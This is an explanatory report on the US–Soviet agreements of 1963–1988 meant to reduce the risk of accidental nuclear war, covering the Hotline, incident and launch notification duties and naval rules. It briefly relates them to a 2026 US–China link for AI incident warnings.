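# US–Soviet Agreements to Reduce the Risk of Accidental War, 1963–1988, and Their Lessons for US–China AI Arrangements

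## What are the five agreements, and what makes an agreement binding?

Between 1963 and 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union signed five agreements to keep accidents, collisions and misread signals from starting a war between them. The first set up the Hotline, a direct text link between Washington and Moscow. The second required each side to report certain nuclear incidents, the third set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, the fourth created a message office in each capital, staffed around the clock, and the fifth required advance notice of long-range missile launches. None of the five removed any weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a link for warnings about serious AI incidents, and the five agreements are an obvious precedent for it.

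### The danger both sides faced

During the 1960s both countries built up intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which take about half an hour to fly from one country to the other. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), fired from closer in, could arrive sooner. Leaders who believed an attack was coming would have had minutes to decide how to respond, and they could not have recalled missiles they had launched in response to a false alarm.

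Many other events could look like an attack. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* lists technical malfunction, human failure, misinterpreted incidents and unauthorized action as conceivable causes of a nuclear war, even with elaborate precautions in place. Both countries also fired long-range missiles from time to time to test them and train crews, according to a 1988 White House statement in the Reagan Library's collection. A warning system that detects a launch cannot immediately show what the launch is for. At sea in the late 1960s, American and Soviet planes flew close to one another, ships bumped, and crews on both sides made threatening movements, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

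In most of these cases, one government knew what had happened, or could soon find out, while the other had to guess, and neither stood to gain from a wrong guess. That probably explains much of why two rivals could agree on this subject, and why so many of the duties they accepted involve sending messages. But a government planning a real attack would also have reason to send a reassuring message. Advance notice partly solves this problem, because the receiving side can compare the notice with what its radars then detect.

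### The agreements at a glance

| Agreement | Signed | Signatories (US; USSR) | Core duty | What sets the duty in motion | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (Memorandum of Understanding on a Direct Communications Link) | 20 June 1963, Geneva | Charles Stelle; Semyon Tsarapkin (both disarmament negotiators) | Set up the link, keep it working, deliver incoming messages promptly to the head of government | Upkeep runs all the time; the arrival of a message triggers delivery. No event obliges a leader to send one | The link itself, a telegraph circuit with radio as backup |
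| Accidents Measures Agreement | 30 September 1971, Washington | William Rogers; Andrei Gromyko (foreign ministers) | Notify the other side at once of certain nuclear incidents and warnings, and in advance of certain missile launches | A possible nuclear detonation nobody can explain, unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or interference with those systems, if war could result; a planned launch beyond national territory towards the other side | Mainly the Hotline for urgent messages; any channel for the rest |
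| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 25 May 1972, Moscow | John Warner (Secretary of the Navy); Admiral Sergei Gorshkov | Keep clear of the other side's ships, do not simulate attacks, warn of hazards, exchange information on collisions | An encounter at sea; a planned activity that endangers ships or aircraft; a collision or other incident | Signals between ships, radio broadcasts to mariners, naval attachés in the two capitals |
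| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) | 15 September 1987, Washington | George Shultz; Eduard Shevardnadze (foreign ministers) | Set up and staff a center in each capital and send listed notifications through it | Upkeep runs all the time; a launch that the 1971 or 1972 agreement already covers triggers a message | Satellite fax link between the centers |
| Ballistic missile launch notification agreement | 31 May 1988, Moscow | George Shultz; Eduard Shevardnadze | Give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area | Any planned launch of an ICBM or SLBM | The NRRCs |

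The later agreements build on the earlier ones. The two foreign ministers attached to the 1987 agreement a protocol listing the notifications that the new centers would carry. The list, which the U.S. State Department reproduces in *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, had two entries. Both were launch notices that the 1971 and 1972 agreements already required, so only the channel for sending them was new. The 1988 agreement extended the requirement to every launch of an ICBM or SLBM, with notices sent through the same centers.

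Washington and Moscow signed other agreements of this kind. Russia Matters, in *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, also lists a 1973 agreement committing the two governments to consult urgently whenever their relations involved a risk of nuclear conflict, and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, such as straying into the other country's territory by mistake. The 1973 text is mostly a promise of general restraint, while the five agreements in the table specify which messages to send, how ships should behave, and what equipment to install.

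### Political understandings and binding agreements

A *political understanding* is a commitment that governments state or share without making it binding in international law. In 1994, for example, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May they would stop aiming strategic nuclear missiles at targets day to day. The announcement was specific and came from the two people in command of the missiles, but it created no legal obligation. Russia Matters describes the commitment's present status as unclear. At the 1985 Geneva summit, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made an even looser commitment on risk reduction centers, agreeing only that experts should explore the idea.

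A *binding agreement* is a text whose parties accept legal obligations under international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title.

The 1963 Hotline text shows that a title can mislead about whether an agreement is binding. It is called a "memorandum of understanding", a label many governments now reserve for documents they do not intend to be binding, but it is worded like a contract. In the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, the two governments "have agreed to establish" the link, and each "shall take the necessary steps" to keep it running. An annex, which the negotiators made an integral part of the memorandum, covers details such as who supplies the teleprinters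 and the one year of spare parts that comes with them.

The US government treated the memorandum accordingly. In 1963 the State Department published it as *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding*, number 5362 in its Treaties and Other International Acts Series. The navies' 1972 agreement, *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*, is number 7379 in the same series. To expand the Hotline in 1984, the two governments signed another formal text, the *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (U.S. State Department).

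Publication is evidence of how the publishing government understood a text, but it does not make the text binding. Here, that evidence is consistent with the wording. Titles also do not determine which texts fall under Article 102 of the UN Charter. As the United Nations (1965) summarized it, the article covers every treaty and international agreement that a member state enters into. The UN publishes the texts governments register in its own treaty series.

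An agreement's subject matter, like its title, does not show whether it is binding. The binding 1972 agreement prohibits American and Soviet crews from simulating attacks on each other's ships. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 countries including the United States, Russia and China accepted in 2014, discourages much the same behavior but is non-binding.

None of the five agreements sends disputes to a court, but one effect of their legal form is to make it harder to let a commitment lapse quietly. A party that wants to leave the 1987 or the 1988 agreement must give twelve months' written notice. The two governments also continued to treat the older agreements as law. In the preamble to the 1988 agreement, they reaffirmed "their obligations" under the agreements of 1971, 1972 and 1987. Obligations can also end up in standing orders. In a 2022 message to its commands, fifty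 years after Warner and Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the U.S. Navy described reports of incidents with Russian forces as "required" under that agreement. However, the Navy sent the message to deal with underreporting, so even required reports are not always made.

A binding agreement can also contain weak obligations. Article 1 of the Accidents Measures Agreement requires each party to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental use of nuclear weapons, but only "as it deems necessary". Under Article 5, which covers other unexplained nuclear incidents, each party may inform the other or ask for information, but doesn't have to. It must act in a way that reduces the chance of a misunderstanding, but it decides how. A weakly worded article in a binding agreement may therefore constrain a government less than a clear political promise would.

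### Executive agreements

For the United States, all five are *executive agreements*, which are international agreements that the president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote the Constitution requires for what American law calls treaties. Under international law, executive agreements are as binding on the country as those treaties.

Agreements that do not go to the Senate can take effect sooner. The INF Treaty, in which the two countries agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles of shorter and intermediate range, did go to the Senate. The two leaders signed it on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force almost six months later, on 1 June 1988, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The launch notification agreement entered into force on 31 May 1988, the day Shultz and Shevardnadze signed it. New START, the US–Russian treaty on strategic weapons,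 took about ten months, from April 2010 to February 2011, based on the dates in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

The 1979 strategic arms limitation treaty, SALT II, required notice of certain ICBM launches. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, the treaty was never ratified, so the requirement never took effect. These five agreements leave the size and equipment of the armed forces alone. A president can more easily conclude such agreements without the Senate, which is probably part of why they could take effect so quickly.

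### Duties that wait for an event

An *event-triggered duty* is an obligation to act only when a specified event occurs or is planned. For example, under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the parties "shall exchange appropriate information" about collisions, incidents that cause damage and other incidents at sea (quoted in Raynova 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). Neither navy has to report anything under this provision in a year without such incidents. When one occurs, the US Navy must give its information to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet Navy must give its information to the American attaché in Moscow.

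A *notification* is a message that one government sends another about a specified event, either before or after it happens. Governments send launch notices beforehand, and as a rule they warn of dangerous activity at sea three to five days ahead. They can report accidents and collisions only afterwards, when the reporting government may be embarrassed or may not yet know what happened.

Triggers also differ in how much judgment they leave to the government that has to act. The 1988 trigger leaves almost none, because a government knows whether it plans to launch an ICBM or SLBM. The 1971 agreement leaves more. It requires notification of unidentified objects on a warning system only if they "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war", and the side that detected them has to make that assessment, presumably quickly. A vague trigger can cover events that the drafters did not foresee, but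 it also lets a reluctant government decide that nothing reportable has occurred.

Other duties in the five agreements don't depend on any event. Each government must keep its end of the Hotline working and staff its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) every day of the year, and representatives of the two centers must meet at least once a year.

All five agreements entered into force on signature. The 1971, 1987 and 1988 texts each have an article providing for this. The body of the 1963 memorandum has no such clause, but the memorandum took effect on the day Stelle and Tsarapkin signed it. The *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* gives 25 May 1972 as the date of both signature and entry into force for the 1972 agreement.

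Each accident, collision or launch therefore triggered a particular duty within an agreement already in force, much as a fire triggers a payment under an existing insurance policy. No such event ever brought one of the agreements into force. This matters for proposals under which governments would take on duties once AI systems do the work of AI research with little human labour. The five agreements are a precedent for a duty that begins when an event occurs under an agreement already in force, but not for an agreement that itself takes effect only when the event occurs.

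Because the agreements took effect early, the parties had time to prepare. The risk reduction centers opened on 1 April 1988, six and a half months after the ministers signed, and the technical protocol provided for testing the satellite circuits before full service began. The 1972 naval agreement also required a joint committee to meet within six months of signature and the parties to review the whole arrangement within a year, whether or not any ships had collided.

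## How did the Cuban missile crisis lead to the 1963 Hotline?

Both governments had proposed a direct link between Washington and Moscow by July 1962, before the crisis, but each proposal was a small part of a disarmament plan that the other side would not accept. After the crisis, the United States offered the link separately, and the Soviet Union accepted.

### Early proposals

Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) dates the proposal for a hotline to 1958 at the latest. Its most persistent advocate was Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who worked on nuclear strategy. In a 1957 essay, he argued that enemies who want to keep a war limited should keep a channel of communication open, because they have to agree on where to stop and can't easily negotiate that once they are fighting. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he extended the argument to all-out nuclear war, which he thought would most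 likely begin by accident or reluctantly. Both sides would then urgently want to end it and would need a way to talk.

Schelling therefore wanted a link that would still work during a war, but the officials who took up the idea mostly wanted one that would help prevent a war. The equipment they installed suited their purpose better than his.

In 1961 Schelling, who was working for the Defense Department, told Henry Owen, a policy planner at the State Department, that the two capitals should be able to dial each other directly. Owen then persuaded Gerard Smith, the head of the policy planning staff, to support the idea. This account comes from *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher 1990), a US Army colonel's study for the Army War College. A public campaign had already begun in March 1960, when Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, published an open letter asking Eisenhower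 and Khrushchev for a telephone line with interpreters on standby day and night. Thousands of his readers wrote letters in support.

The idea also met plenty of resistance. State Department officials disliked the idea of a president talking to the Soviet leader without their knowledge. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, warned of Russian tricks, and the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, ran its own letter campaign. Kennedy himself wavered. Thacher quotes him as calling instant communication with the Soviet Union "vitally important". But on 23 July 1962, according to *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*, he told reporters that he had not arranged a line, and that the trouble between the two governments was a difference of viewpoint, not a lack of communications.

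By then both governments had formally proposed better communications at Geneva, where the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee was discussing "general and complete disarmament", meaning the abolition of national armed forces in stages. The Soviet Union had called for safeguards against surprise attack as early as 1954, but a 1958 conference of experts on the subject ended without a result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements* describes the proposals that followed. In September 1961 Kennedy presented a disarmament program to the UN General Assembly that included an international commission to study, among other risks, "failure of communication". The American draft treaty of April 1962 proposed rapid and reliable communications among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. The Soviet draft of March 1962 had no similar provision, but on 16 July Soviet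 negotiators added provisions for improved communications between heads of government, exchanges of military missions, advance notice of large troop movements and a ban on multinational military maneuvers.

The Soviet Union offered its measures, including the communications link, only as part of its whole disarmament program, which the United States would not accept. So although both sides agreed that a link would be useful, their agreement produced no results that summer.

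### Slow messages in October 1962

In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, about 180 kilometers from the American mainland, and imposed a naval blockade. Kennedy and Khrushchev then had to bargain through their embassies. In April 1963, Time magazine reported that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) describes a message from Khrushchev that took more than 12 hours to process. The longer figure seems to include translation, which may explain some of the gap. Either delay was many times longer than an ICBM's flight between the two countries.

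Messages were slow because the sending government had to encode them and pass them to an embassy over ordinary commercial lines, and officials at the other end had to decode, translate and deliver them. A 1963 *New York Times* report, reproduced on the blog Dead Presidents Daily (2007), lists these steps and describes the Hotline as a direct result of the delays. At the end of the crisis, Khrushchev gave up on the diplomatic route and, as DW's *Ukraine war* recounts, announced in a public broadcast on Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles.

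Communication was slow, and Miller points out that Kennedy's advisers also had contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to speculate about what Moscow wanted. A faster circuit would have delivered the letters sooner and let Kennedy ask which one counted, though Khrushchev might not have answered.

### From the working paper to the signature

On 12 December 1962, the United States gave the Geneva committee a working paper on reducing the risk of war "through accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". In it, the United States warned that in a crisis one side might misjudge a sudden military change and respond quickly and out of proportion, before the other side could explain.

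The Americans said that governments could adopt the paper's measures together or separately. Earlier that spring and summer, each side had instead placed its communications proposal inside a draft disarmament treaty. The Americans also thought it neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use a link. They wanted to reserve it for emergencies, such as a military crisis that directly threatened one of the two countries and moved too fast for normal consultation.

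Almost four months later, on Friday, 5 April 1963, the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, accepted the link at a public session of the committee. He and his American counterpart, Charles Stelle, first met privately to discuss it the following Tuesday, according to the N.Z. Press Association's report from Geneva, *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*. Thacher counts nineteen negotiating sessions between 6 May and 20 June, when the two men signed the agreement. The link began operating on 30 August.

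Tsarapkin's announcement surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the Cuban crisis. Miller's source is the memoir of Mason Willrich, who drafted the American negotiators' instructions, so this is an American interpretation of Soviet motives. The dates are consistent with it, since Moscow insisted on the whole package in July, before the crisis, and accepted one item from a list in April, after it. But the American offer had also changed, in December, and it is unclear from the dates how much of the Soviet shift was due to the crisis and how much to the chance to accept one measure alone.

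The link was also easy to accept because it required no observers or inspections and didn't affect either side's forces. Kennedy's 1961 program, by contrast, had included observation posts at major transport centers and air bases, which would have put foreign observers inside the Soviet Union. While the link was still only an idea, CIA analysts predicted in a memorandum that Khrushchev would probably favor it, especially for the prestige it would bring him and his country. Cuba probably gave both leaders the motive to set up the link, and they could do so without settling anything else.

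### What the memorandum required

The Kennedy administration called the hotline agreement "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader agreements would follow (*White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, 1963). It was the first arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

The annex provided for two duplex circuits, which could carry messages in both directions at once. The main one was a telegraph wire from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the other was a radio circuit through Tangier, according to the copy of the text in *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The radio circuit served as the backup and also carried technical coordination between the operators.

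Each side wrote in its own language. The Soviet Union supplied Washington with four sets of Russian-alphabet teleprinters, and the United States supplied Moscow with four sets in English, both free of charge. The receiving government translated each message, which kept the sender from issuing a bad translation of its own words but meant that leaders still needed a translator before they could read it.

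The negotiators chose text rather than the telephone that Hollywood and Gorkin both imagined, and Thacher gives several reasons. A written message gives leaders time to translate, think and consult advisers, and it leaves an exact record. Leaders speaking spontaneously might misunderstand each other, and they couldn't take back what they had said. According to Time, Kennedy also worried that a few heated words over a telephone might lead to war.

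Encryption was more delicate. Neither side wanted to show the other its best cipher machines or reveal what it knew about the other's, so the negotiators didn't consider the latest devices. The United States sold the Soviet Union four sets of encoding equipment. Under the annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding*, each government prepared the tapes carrying the keys to its own messages, so it didn't have to trust the other to make them. It gave the tapes to the other country's embassy. Soviet tapes for the Washington terminal, for example, went to the American embassy in Moscow.

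Each government was responsible for the link on its own territory and named an agency to maintain it. Neither had the right to inspect the other's end, but inspection was probably unnecessary because a failure would show up on the circuit.

The memorandum required the two governments only to build the link, maintain it and deliver messages promptly. It begins "For use in time of emergency" but doesn't define an emergency. Neither leader had to send a message, even in an emergency, or reply to one. The two governments first took on a duty to send urgent warnings over the link in the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement.

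### The 1967 war and later uses

For almost four years the two governments exchanged only New Year's greetings over the link, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. On the morning of 5 June 1967, war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbors. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, sent President Lyndon Johnson a message at 7:47 a.m. Washington time. It arrived 12 minutes later, much faster than in 1962. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, learned only then that the American terminal was in his own building, the Pentagon. The yearly greetings had evidently not taught senior officials how the system worked. McNamara had the line extended to the White House.

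Johnson and Kosygin exchanged twenty Hotline messages during the Six-Day War. Johnson used several to assure Kosygin that the United States also wanted Israel to stop. Kosygin complained that events did not match what Johnson told him, and on the morning of 10 June he wrote that Johnson's information about a halt to Israeli operations in Syria was "not borne out". Neither leader controlled Israel, and Kosygin could learn from the Hotline only what Johnson believed, or wanted him to believe, about what its army was doing.

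In another message that morning, Kosygin threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and warned of a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe". McNamara recalled that Johnson thought a tough response was necessary and ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that the Hotline intensified the crisis at that moment. The State Department's narrative, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, is more favorable. According to it, the United States used the link to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and the link "proved its worth". Both accounts may be right, since the fleet moved more than once and the leaders wrote for more than one purpose. The crisis eased later on 10 June, at least partly because Israel had finished taking the Golan Heights, so the ceasefire can't be credited to the messages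 alone.

The hotline had also been idle for weeks as the war approached. Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, two historians whom Miller cites, read this as a sign that Moscow did not want to calm the situation. Whatever the reason, the memorandum did not require either leader to use the hotline sooner.

The later uses that Thacher lists also concerned wars involving other countries: the India–Pakistan war of 1971, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The list may be incomplete, because the US government kept the number of uses secret. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that a 1971 message he helped draft was meant "to keep up the pressure". Jimmy Carter claimed that his 1979 message on Afghanistan was the toughest of his presidency. None of the listed messages was an urgent explanation of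 an accident or false alarm, which is the use most people associate with the Hotline.

The Obama administration's warning to Moscow on 31 October 2016 about interference in the US election probably doesn't belong on the list of Hotline messages, though many accounts say it was sent over the "red phone". Officials used a channel for cyber incidents that the two governments had set up in 2013, which runs through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the centers are separate from the Hotline, which only heads of government use.

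Thacher argues that by 1990 the Hotline and its successors had proved to be a deterrent to war. He points out that leaders used the link in several crises and that no war between them followed, but this is also consistent with the link having made no difference. It is easier to show that the leaders found the link useful, since they used it repeatedly and kept paying to improve it.

### The upgrades of 1971, 1984 and 1988

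The original hotline cable ran through four other countries and was easy to break. Thacher collects press reports of the failures. A Danish bulldozer operator cut the cable near Copenhagen in April 1965, and a manhole fire in Maryland knocked out a circuit the next month. A Finnish farmer plowed through the cable, a Soviet freighter that ran aground in Denmark severed it, and a thief supposedly stole twenty feet of it without knowing what it was.

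On 30 September 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits. A working group under the SALT delegations had negotiated the text. The United States provided one circuit through Intelsat, a commercial satellite system, and the Soviet Union the other through its Molniya satellites. Messages no longer had to cross third countries, and if one system failed, the other would still work. After building ground stations and testing the circuits for almost four years, the two governments put them into service in January 1978. They then shut down the radio circuit and kept the wire circuit as a backup. Thacher puts the new system's reliability at 99.9 percent. The teleprinters still ran at 66 words a minute, however, so a 1,000-word message took about 15 minutes to send.

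The next agreement was meant to make the hotline faster by adding fax machines. President Reagan proposed them in May 1983, after Congress had ordered a study of ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Negotiators met in Moscow that August and, after three more rounds, signed an agreement in Washington on 17 July 1984. Leaders could now send whole pages, including maps and charts, which would help if one side had to show the other where a stray missile was heading. The U.S. Department of State's published text provides for encryption with random data on floppy disks, and for fax machines of the same make and model at both ends. The Soviet Union paid for its equipment. The two governments also agreed to review the link as necessary, because communications technology was changing fast.

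The two countries negotiated this while the United States was deploying new medium-range missiles in Europe and relations were very poor. Moscow declined to discuss two other American proposals from 1983, a link between the two militaries and faster lines to the embassies. In 1963, too, it had accepted only the link between leaders.

The fax service began operating in 1986, and the two governments updated the agreement by an exchange of notes on 24 June 1988. According to Thacher, the fax machines had proved so reliable that operators switched off the teletype circuits that year. Since January 2008 the link has also carried email.

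### Objections and replies

The Hotline could give leaders false confidence. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that it might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and the strategist Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991, after the satellite upgrade. If they were right, the link would fail in the case that Schelling cared about most, when two governments are trying to stop a nuclear war that has already begun. Ball proposed building a better link, since the cost was trivial next to the stakes, and Thacher suggested high-orbit satellites and dispersed radio stations. This weakness matters much less for accidents and false alarms in peacetime, when the equipment would still be intact.

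The worry that an attacker would send reassuring messages is harder to answer, and Miller grants it. The CIA analysts had a milder fear, that Khrushchev might call every time an American reconnaissance plane flew near the Soviet Union or bombers held a large exercise, to press the United States to cut back. Defenders of the Hotline can reply that a government can lie or complain just as well through an ambassador, and that the receiving side can check a message against its own intelligence. But the link's speed can make checking harder. Simon and Simon found that in 1967 leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats because reports of it moved more slowly than the Hotline messages. Using text instead of voice gives leaders some time to get advice, though they may not use it if they feel rushed.

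Allies had reason to worry that the two strongest powers might use a private line to settle matters without them. The CIA analysts expected trouble in both alliances, and pointed to Chinese suspicion of Soviet dealings with Washington. In April 1963 the United States was cool to British interest in the new link. Still, Thacher reports that the allies strongly supported the Hotline after Cuba, and two of them soon addressed the concern by arranging their own links to Moscow. France agreed on a direct line in 1966, and Britain followed in 1967 with a teletype circuit between the prime minister's residence and the Kremlin.

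## What did the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement oblige each side to report?

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971 required each side to report certain nuclear incidents, warnings and missile launches. The 1963 memorandum had set up a link between the two leaders but did not require them to use it.

The agreement's wording fits false alarms poorly. Between 1979 and 1983, both countries' warning systems showed missile attacks that were not happening, and the agreement probably did not require either government to report these errors.

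### Accidents and third countries at the SALT talks

The two governments opened the SALT talks in November 1969 to negotiate limits on strategic weapons. According to the U.S. State Department, early discussions alongside the main negotiations showed that both sides were worried about accidental war. The delegations therefore set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on upgrading the Hotline. By the summer of 1971 the negotiators had settled the main issues, and the delegations sent draft texts home. The governments signed the Accidents Measures Agreement and the Hotline upgrade on the same day that year, almost eight months before they agreed the first limits on weapons in May 1972.

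The Soviet Union had originally wanted much more than an exchange of information. Gerard Smith led the American delegation, and a footnote to the published edition of his *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (Smith 1970) summarizes what his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, proposed on 30 April 1970. Semenov wanted measures against accidental and unauthorized launches, some of them joint, and agreed courses of action if a launch happened anyway. He also wanted to make it less likely that a "provocative attack by a third party" would start a war. His only concrete example was a geographic limit on patrols by missile submarines, which would have restricted what the two navies could do.

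The fear behind "provocative attack" was that another country might draw the superpowers into a war, perhaps by an attack that one of them blamed on the other. China was the obvious candidate, since it had nuclear weapons and had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. Nixon, at least, made this connection. The U.S. Department of State's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* describes a June 1970 memorandum in which Kissinger explained that the Soviet idea of a limited agreement was to allow missile defenses only against third countries. Nixon underlined the passage and wrote "very significant! China" beside it.

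Semenov later handed Smith a note on the subject at a concert in Vienna. Kissinger raised it with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, on 9 July. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger remarked that the note seemed almost to propose an alliance against countries that had committed provocative acts. He said Washington was studying the technical means of notification, and he expected no undue problem with them. He saw more difficulty in the political implications, because cooperation of the kind Moscow suggested would significantly change postwar international relations.

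Dobrynin gave way quickly. He said that the Soviet delegation in Vienna had drafted the formulation, that he had doubted it himself, and that the clause would not become a sticking point. But he also said that the major political fact for Moscow was an agreement on provocative attack, whatever its individual clauses said. It is hard to tell from this how much the Soviet leadership cared about the idea. Kissinger told Dobrynin that Nixon considered the political aspect the most significant and wanted to deal with it at a higher level than SALT, and he used the opening to press for a summit.

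The final text contains no clause on provocative attack and no limit on submarine patrols. The two governments instead declared in the preamble that the agreement was "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country", presumably to reassure China and their own allies.

Washington also wanted to avoid close cooperation on accidents. Smith revised his statement of 12 May 1970 on instructions from Washington, so that it would not suggest the two countries might set up joint systems to deal with accidental or unauthorized launches, according to Lambert's *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973), a history from the US arms control agency. Under the agreement that followed, each country looks after its own safeguards and sends messages to the other.

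The reason the two governments signed this part of the package first is less clear. In July 1970 Kissinger refused to separate limits on missile defenses from limits on offensive missiles, and he rejected a partial accord when Dobrynin asked why they could not settle for one. Dobrynin still spoke of accidental war as one part of a larger agreement. But Kissinger objected to splitting defensive from offensive weapons, and he had already said that the United States was prepared in principle to discuss accidents. Once Moscow dropped the clauses on third countries, a separate agreement on notification would give neither side an advantage in the arms negotiations. As with the Hotline in 1963, the governments signed what they could agree on without settling the rest.

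### The argument over launching on warning

The same round of talks included a sharp exchange about what a government should do when its warning system shows an attack. On 27 April 1970 Semenov argued that an enemy might strike missile silos and find them empty, because early warning would have let the other side launch its missiles before they were hit. This policy, known as launch on warning, protects missiles from a surprise attack, but it also means a false alarm could start a war.

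On 12 May Smith asked whether Semenov meant that a government should launch its ICBMs solely on "possibly fallible" signals from its warning systems. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer at the talks, advised Semenov not to answer at once. As Lambert recounts, Ogarkov later complained privately to an American general, Royal Allison, that Allison, as a military man, should know the answer. When Allison said he did not, Ogarkov claimed the Soviets had been applying training doctrine from American manuals.

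The American delegation began to suspect that Moscow believed the United States had a launch-on-warning policy. The delegation thought this uncertainty might help deter an attack but could also be dangerous, and on balance it preferred to correct the mistake. On 19 May Smith quoted Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, who had called launching on warning a very dangerous strategy that the country should not follow. Smith said he would welcome a similar Soviet statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification, and another Soviet delegate later told the Americans his side considered the question closed.

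The exchange shows that the negotiators knew warning systems could be wrong. It does not prove where the agreement's article on warning systems came from, because Semenov had insisted that his original remark had nothing to do with accidental or provocative launches. The Americans had explained their policy without getting a matching Soviet assurance, which gave them more reason to want information from Moscow in an emergency.

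### The duties and their qualifying words

The first five of the nine articles contain the main duties.

| Article | What each government must do | When | Words that limit the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons | All the time | "as it deems necessary" |
| 2 | Report an accidental, unauthorized or other unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation; if the weapon is its own, try to make it harmless or destroy it | Immediately | "which could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war" |
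| 3 | Report unidentified objects that its missile warning systems detect, or signs of interference with those systems or their communications | Immediately | "if such occurrences could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war" |
| 4 | Report planned missile launches | In advance | Only launches that go "beyond its national territory in the direction of the other Party" |
| 5 | In other unexplained nuclear incidents, act so as to reduce the chance of being misinterpreted | During the incident | It may inform the other side or ask for information "when in its view, this is warranted" |

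Article 1 imposes the weakest obligation. It does not require either government to describe its safeguards to the other, and a government that did nothing for years could say it had considered its safeguards and found them adequate.

Article 2 applies to an incident that is accidental, unauthorized or unexplained, involves a possible detonation, and could lead to nuclear war. A bomb that falls from an aircraft over the government's own territory might meet the first two conditions but not the third. A missile fired at the other country without authority would clearly meet all three. When the article applies, the government whose weapon is involved must also do everything it can to stop the weapon from causing damage, though the article doesn't specify how. This is the only part of the agreement that requires a government to prevent harm during an incident as well as communicate about it.

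Article 2 requires reports on more than a government's own weapons. If an unexplained nuclear explosion somewhere else could lead to war between the two countries, the wording would seem to require each government to tell the other what it knew. Article 3 likewise covers unidentified objects whatever their origin. The agreement can therefore still help in the case Moscow feared, even though the negotiators left out the Soviet clause on provocative attack, because it obliges the superpowers to talk before either blames the other for a third party's attack.

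Articles 1 and 5 use the phrases "as it deems necessary" and "in its view", which expressly leave each government to decide whether an event "could create a risk" of nuclear war. Articles 2 and 3 contain no such phrase, so on the ordinary meaning of the words, a government could violate either article by failing to report a dangerous incident, even if it honestly thought the incident was harmless. In practice, the government that has the information also decides whether to send it, and the other side may never learn that anything happened. The difference in wording matters mainly afterwards, because it gives the other government a legal ground for complaint.

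Article 3 also raises a problem of timing, because a warning is most alarming in the first few minutes, before anybody has checked whether the objects are real. A government that reports immediately must reveal what its radars and satellites can see to the country it suspects of attacking, and that country's denial would prove little. If the government waits to check, it may find that there is no longer any danger to report. Immediate notice seems most useful when both governments already doubt that either of them is responsible, for example because the object might be a third country's missile or space debris.

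Article 3 also requires each side to report signs of interference with its warning systems. If a warning satellite suddenly stops working, its owner may suspect that the other side has disabled it as the first step in an attack. Reporting the signs of interference gives the other government a chance to explain. The article does not prohibit interference.

Article 4 contains the clearest reporting duty, and it applies whether or not there is a risk of war. But it did not cover many test launches. Moscow did not have to report missiles fired from the western Soviet Union at the Kamchatka test range in the far east under Article 4, because they landed on Soviet territory. The article also does not define "in the direction of" or set a minimum notice period, so a message shortly before launch would technically be "in advance". The 1988 agreement later removed most of these gaps for long-range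 ballistic missiles.

Under Article 5, a government can ask for information about an unexplained nuclear incident, but the other government does not have to answer. The right to ask may still help in a tense moment, because the other side is less likely to take a question as an accusation when it follows an agreed procedure.

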